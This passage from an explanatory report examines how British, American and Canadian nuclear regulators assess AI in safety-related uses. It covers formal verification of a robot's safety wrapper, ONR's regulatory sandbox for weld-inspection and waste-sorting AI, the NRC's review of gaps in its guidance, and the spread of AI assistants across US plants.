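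ONR's usual approach to computer-based safety systems combines evidence of good practice throughout development with an independent assessment of the finished system. Adelard find that AI weakens both. The industry has not settled on good practice for developing AI, and independent assessors can do little with a trained model except test it from the outside. British licensees therefore have to rely more on their argument about the whole system.

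### A test case: the inspection robot

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) tried out this kind of argument on a hypothetical robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility, measures radiation and sends the readings to a remote station. A separate controller, which they call a safety wrapper, sits between the navigation software and the controls that move the robot.

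The wrapper has three modes. In Patrol mode, the robot moves at full speed. When radiation passes a first threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution mode and slows the robot. Above a second threshold, it switches to Emergency Retrieval mode, and the robot stops and waits for someone to recover it. The wrapper blocks commands from the operator and the navigation software in Caution and Emergency Retrieval modes.

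The researchers checked the design by model checking, a mathematical method that examines every state a model can reach. Using a tool called FDR4, they explored 209 states of the wrapper and confirmed that it is deterministic, so the same events always lead to the same behaviour, and that it can never reach a state with no possible next step. Ordinary testing, however extensive, could not give the same assurance about a neural network that processes images.

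They also used PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities, to study whole missions. Their model assumes a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, which gives a robot that attempts all four moves about a 4% chance of entering one (1 − 0.99⁴). The calculation is sound, but for a robot with AI navigation, the 1% figure would depend on the failure probability that the regulators say nobody can quantify.

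A formal check is also useful only if its formula expresses the intended requirement. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one PRISM property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The published formula instead requires every mission to encounter warning-level radiation at some point while the robot is in Caution mode. A mission with only safe readings would violate it, even if the wrapper worked correctly. A licensee using such evidence would need someone to check the formulas as well as the results.

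The wrapper is a conventional state machine with hand-written rules, and the researchers leave learned components to future work. The results therefore support the regulators' strategy of surrounding AI with simple equipment, but they do not verify a learned model or show that a real robot's sensors and software would behave as modelled. Stopping may also be unsafe, since the robot stops where radiation is high and a person may have to fetch it.

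Abeywickrama and colleagues match the three modes to regions two, three and four of the trilateral paper's grid, and describe these regions as increasing in autonomy and consequence. Region three does have more serious consequences than region two, but it has less autonomy, because a person makes the decision. Caution mode does not fit region three because it blocks the operator's commands. The modes also depend on the radiation level, whereas the grid sorts systems by the consequences of an AI failure.

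### From principles to evidence

The robot study shows that a principle such as "limit the AI's outputs" leaves out much of the detail needed to demonstrate that a particular limit works. Adelard criticise AI principles in general for this omission, without singling out the trilateral paper. They argue that the industry must turn principles into claims, divide these into smaller claims, and decide what evidence would support each one. They also warn that a system can meet every principle and still be unsafe.

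The regulators advise licensees to monitor for drift, but a safety case needs a more specific claim than "we monitor for drift". A licensee might claim, for example, that its monitor will detect an ageing temperature sensor before the AI's error exceeds two degrees. It would then need evidence of how quickly such sensors deteriorate, how the AI responds to bad readings and how often the monitor misses them. The trilateral paper does not specify what to claim or what evidence would be enough.

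Principles can also conflict. A decision tree may be easier to explain than a neural network but less accurate, and the trilateral paper gives no rule for choosing between them. The choice depends on the use, so a general document could not settle every case, but worked examples would help.

ONR, summarising Adelard's work in April 2026, report that researchers have not found suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. But ONR think the industry can successfully use AI alongside conventional technology in a wide range of applications. They also see signs that suitable system designs may allow licensees to demonstrate adequate safety in some cases, though the report is not a formal regulatory position. An AI controller would still have no accepted route to approval if no other equipment could stop its dangerous outputs.

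## How regulators have used the paper since 2024

ONR has tested the trilateral paper most fully so far, through a regulatory sandbox it ran from September 2025 to March 2026. A sandbox is a structured exercise in which regulators and companies work out how to justify a new technology, without granting approval. The NRC has concentrated on whether its existing rules can accommodate AI, and the CNSC on which new technologies need its attention first.

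### The UK sandbox

ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England, had tried the method on two AI uses in 2023. A government fund for regulators' AI projects paid for the new exercise. ONR used the four-region model to choose a direction for the work. It wanted the industry to shift its attention gradually from region one, where autonomy and consequences are low, towards the centre of the grid, where both are higher and the uses are more valuable.

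Four companies brought projects they were already considering. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, wanted AI to read weld radiographs. Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites, wanted AI to characterise and sort waste. The Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator joined ONR on the welds, and the Environment Agency joined it on the waste. All the models were of a fairly tractable kind that learns a single task from labelled examples and then stays fixed. The sandbox did not cover generative AI or systems that keep learning in use.

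After a series of online workshops, the participants met in person to draft parts of a mock assurance case, which is built like a safety case but can also cover security and the environment. It rested on three claims:

- The requirements for the system are defined well enough.
- The system meets those requirements at the start.
- The system will continue to meet them.

In the welding project, one AI component looks for flaws such as pores and lack of fusion, and a second classifies each flaw as acceptable or needing action. A radiographer then reviews every film with a flaw that needs action, but only a sample of the films the AI has cleared. ONR estimates this could save about £20 million on a typical new power station.

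This arrangement protects better against false alarms than against missed defects. Suppose 100 films show actionable defects, the AI finds 90 of them, in line with its target, and the radiographer samples one in ten of the cleared films. On average, the radiographer will see one of the ten missed defects, and the other nine will go undetected. The sampling is therefore useful mainly for measuring how often the AI misses defects, since it catches few of them. The target is the current industry standard, so the industry already tolerates some misses, and the plant has other layers of protection.

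The developers also trained and tested their models only on images with defects. These tests give little evidence of how often the AI would raise a false alarm on a sound weld, and most welds are sound. ONR wants the requirements to set the balance between false alarms, which cause unnecessary rework, and missed defects, which create a safety risk.

One of the waste projects uses video of falling sludge. The AI measures how each drop changes shape, estimates how runny the sludge is, and advises an operator how far to fill a storage skip. The preliminary goal is for the AI to be right about at least two drops in every three. The developers had no training data yet and expected to create some by dropping materials with known properties in a test rig. Sellafield has published an estimated saving of £100 million to £500 million.

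The other waste project separates intermediate-level waste from less radioactive items. Operators now do this by eye and check with a gamma detector, and no item ends up in the wrong category. The developers want to work faster without losing that accuracy, but their AI's detection performance is currently only about 80%. According to ONR, the design uses a conventional gamma detector to verify the items the AI has identified. That would catch wrong identifications, but an item the AI missed might never reach the detector, so a real safety case would need to explain what happens to it.

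### What the sandbox found

ONR identified no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. It did not approve any of them, and it said when announcing the report that an independent team will make any later decision about a real system. In some of the projects, other steps in the work would partly make up for an AI failure, so the sandbox provides little evidence about systems in region four, whose safety may depend on the AI itself.

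Some of the technical findings apply well beyond these projects, including those on scarce defect data and on revalidation after changes. ONR wants developers to decide whether substitute data are acceptable before building a model that depends on them.

A licensee may buy its AI from a supplier but cannot transfer its legal responsibility, so it has to be what ONR calls an "intelligent customer", able to judge what it is buying. ONR found that few people in the nuclear sector have the necessary skills. A supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret, or update its software in a way that undermines the licensee's evidence. Unless the contract addresses these issues early on, the licensee's safety case could depend on information it has no right to see.

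ONR wants both licensees and regulators to combine knowledge of AI with knowledge of the job, since someone has to work out how a model's errors could lead to harm. Hiring AI specialists would not be enough. ONR also wants safety cases to cover whether staff will lose skills as they come to rely on AI. This matters most when a person makes the final decision or has to take over because the AI is unavailable.

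ONR's most practical suggestion is to start with strict controls and relax them as operators gain experience. A waste plant could check nearly everything at first, count the AI's errors, and then drop the checks that turn out to be unnecessary. This would provide the operating evidence that AI systems usually lack, as long as early failures do no harm and the plant's design allows the controls to change.

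Sandboxing is expensive, however. The sandbox occupied more than 20 people from ten organisations for seven months, and ONR has so far relied on competitive government grants to run such exercises. It is considering industry funding and a lighter review that would check early designs only for fundamental flaws. It also planned to finish a handbook for future sandboxes by the end of 2026 and to review progress on the projects in early 2027.

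### The NRC's review of its own rules

The NRC's October 2024 review started from rules instead of particular uses of AI. A contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, did the analysis, beginning with the NRC's regulatory guides. These describe acceptable ways to comply with the regulations and are often more detailed than the regulations. For each guide, the researchers asked whether AI could be used within its scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate help in evaluating the result.

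According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, they found potential gaps in 71 guides, roughly one in seven of those reviewed. The gaps fall into eight groups:

| Subject | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Manual actions | Guides assume that a person does work that AI could do |
| Special computations | Guides give too little help in evaluating calculations made with AI |
| Testing before operation | Test programmes name specific systems and may leave out AI |
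| Control-room conditions | Guides aim to keep the room habitable, but a fully autonomous plant might need to protect only the equipment |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | Guides assume that people do the routine checks; this is the largest group |
| Safety software | Guides are adequate but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
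| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should still learn and whether AI needs a way to hand control back |

The researchers then checked the regulations for conflicts and found fewer. Most regulations require an action without specifying that a person must do it, and most leave the method of calculation open. The clearest exceptions are the regulations on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a material's resistance to cracking). These call for models based on physics, so a model that had only learned patterns from data would not comply.

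The NRC therefore describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI. An applicant can infer from this that the rules probably permit an AI system, but not how to show that the system is safe. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who helped write the trilateral paper, made a similar distinction at an event in February 2025. He described the regulations as fairly flexible but expected it to be harder to verify that an AI system is explainable enough to meet them (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025).

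An NRC working group considered in 2025 how to address the gaps. Dennis (2025) reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete. The group discussed nine options and preferred some form of new guidance, such as a technical report, a desk guide for staff or one regulatory guide covering all uses of AI. It least favoured revising the old guides one by one, relying on industry standards, writing new regulations and changing nothing. It recommended that each part of the agency choose the form of guidance that suits its work, starting with topics, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity, where AI will soon affect regulated activities.

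Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records that industry asked the NRC to consider sandboxes for AI in safety-related uses, which would be closer to the British approach. The working group's nearest equivalent was a tabletop exercise with two national laboratories. The group expected the results to help staff evaluate a variety of uses.

The trilateral paper has partly served in place of NRC guidance. In the March 2025 talk *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*, Dennis (2025) presented the paper's five areas as principles to use in the absence of consensus standards. At the February event, Dennis called human factors and existing engineering principles "a perfect starting point" for companies considering AI in the near term. That advice is sensible, but the paper has gained no legal force since 2024.

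### Does goal-setting regulation have an advantage?

ONR concluded that the sandbox had confirmed the advantage ONR claims for the UK's goal-setting framework over rules-based regimes. The sandbox could not show this, because it included no rules-based regime for comparison. It showed at most that the UK framework had not ruled out a few projects at an early stage.

The American review suggests that the difference is real but smaller than ONR implies. The US rules on core cooling and fracture toughness support ONR's case, since a British licensee could at least argue for using a learned model in those areas. Elsewhere, the NRC's regulations also mostly leave the choice of method open, and the problems are in the guidance beneath them. Britain has the same problem. Research that ONR published in 2021 found its safety principles strong, but concluded that the associated guidance would need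 interpretation and additional reasoning before anyone could apply it meaningfully to AI. A licensee's freedom to choose its evidence is less useful when neither it nor the regulator knows how much is enough.

### Canada's follow-up

Canada's framework combines prescriptive and performance-based rules and lets licensees propose alternatives, according to Morin, Gromek and Bounagui of the CNSC. The CNSC has published less about AI since 2024 than the US and UK regulators, and most of its relevant work concerns new technology in general.

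The most informative item, *Assessment Methodology for Prioritizing Regulatory Readiness for Advanced Technologies* (Baskey and Moss, 2026), ranks 30 technologies by a weighted score that combines relevance to nuclear work, commercial viability, stakeholder acceptance and the regulator's readiness. Generative AI and the remote operation of nuclear facilities were rated as high priorities with low regulatory readiness, which Baskey and Moss take as a sign that both need targeted guidance. The scores are based on expert judgement, with some input from AI, so the ranking reflects where CNSC specialists see problems more than it measures those problems.

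The CNSC has also changed binding rules, replacing Canada's nuclear security regulations in autumn 2025. Its *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) describes the updated regulations as removing barriers to new technology and makes readiness for new technologies a priority for the year. Neither the regulations nor the priority is specific to AI or depends on the trilateral paper.

### International work that builds on the paper

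The three regulators considered writing a sequel. In December 2024, Churchill listed possible subjects, including security and the use of AI with digital twins, drones and robots, or remote operation. It would also have explained how the three agencies were still aligned. The regulators do not seem to have published it. In November 2026, the NRC's page on its international AI work still listed only the 2024 paper under its collaboration with Canada and the UK.

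The same page describes a newer project with France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, and GRS, a German nuclear safety research organisation. The NRC says it builds on the trilateral paper and is meant to turn principles into a practical method. The project concerns natural language processing, which is software that analyses ordinary text. In the American part, the software helps staff classify plants' reports of things that went wrong and spot patterns in them, while experts keep the final judgement.

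The project has a narrower subject than the trilateral paper, and a different one, because the regulators themselves would be the main users of the AI. An AI error would not directly affect a reactor, but it might lead a regulator to overlook a pattern of pump failures and miss a chance to prevent the next one. The project should produce the kind of worked examples the trilateral paper lacks, but they will not show a licensee how to justify AI in plant equipment.

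### International work alongside the paper

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, has run an exercise much like ONR's sandbox. Its International Regulatory Laboratory, or RegLab, brought together regulators, licensees and technologists to study an AI system that looks for anomalies in live data from a nuclear plant. ONR took part and drew on RegLab's methods for its own sandbox. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes the results of RegLab's first cycle.

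The participants saw value in using AI to detect problems early but were cautious about using it to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. For that use, they wanted several different barriers against failure, such as a physics model or fixed rules to check the AI's output. They concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the consequences are serious. This matches the trilateral paper's advice to surround AI with conventional equipment, but some of the same regulators were involved in both, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

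RegLab also raised the possibility that if an AI system gives a regulator live access to information about a plant's condition, people may start to expect the regulator to act on that information. This could blur the licensee's responsibility for safety. The participants recommended setting up a group to write technical guidance on topics such as validation, uncertainty and operating limits for AI systems.

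The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own guidance, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which is part of a series on good practices and practical examples. ONR describes it as a broad introduction to current uses that also covers data, explainability and how people interact with AI. In April 2026, ONR was still helping to write a follow-up on safety and security. Both IAEA documents are separate from the trilateral paper, but the trilateral paper's planned sequel would have drawn on IAEA publications as well as the 2024 principles.

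### "Super intelligence" at the NRC

Since the executive order of September 2026, anyone following the American work has to search for "super intelligence" (SI) as well as "AI". The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies and that some pages will keep "AI" during the transition.

The NRC's new term, "superintelligence", also covers a modest program that sorts event reports, whereas writers on AI generally use the word for a machine that far exceeds human abilities. The change of term therefore does not mean that the agency has begun to regulate a more powerful class of system, or that the trilateral principles now cover one.

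### AI assistants in US plants

CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote their paper when the nuclear industry had little experience of using AI. Two months after they published it, the Californian company Atomic Canyon announced the installation of its software at the Diablo Canyon power plant, reportedly the first generative AI system on site at a US nuclear plant. In August 2026 the company launched NIVA, an assistant for the whole US fleet, after a six-month pilot whose users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. By October, operators had received offers to adopt AI that year at nearly all of the 94 US reactors and had accepted for most of them, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

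World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants that help staff find information. One answers questions from technical guides and standards, and the other searches records of past events at nuclear plants by meaning instead of exact keywords. Neither controls equipment, and much of their use probably belongs in region one.

The region depends on the question, though. If an engineer planning maintenance on a safety pump asks about earlier failures, the work moves into region three, where safety depends on a person checking the answer. The engineer can open the reports the assistant found and see whether it described them correctly, but it is much harder to notice a relevant report that the assistant missed. Because most of the fleet uses similar tools, engineers at several plants could miss the same report, which is a new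 form of the common-cause problem.

Atomic Canyon also planned to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later in 2026, and its wider platform can connect to a plant's procedures and maintenance history.

The rapid adoption does not show that anyone has solved the harder problem of relying on AI for safety. In April 2026, ONR still found only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. The assistants in US plants use generative AI, which the British sandbox excluded and for which the CNSC's specialists found low regulatory readiness.
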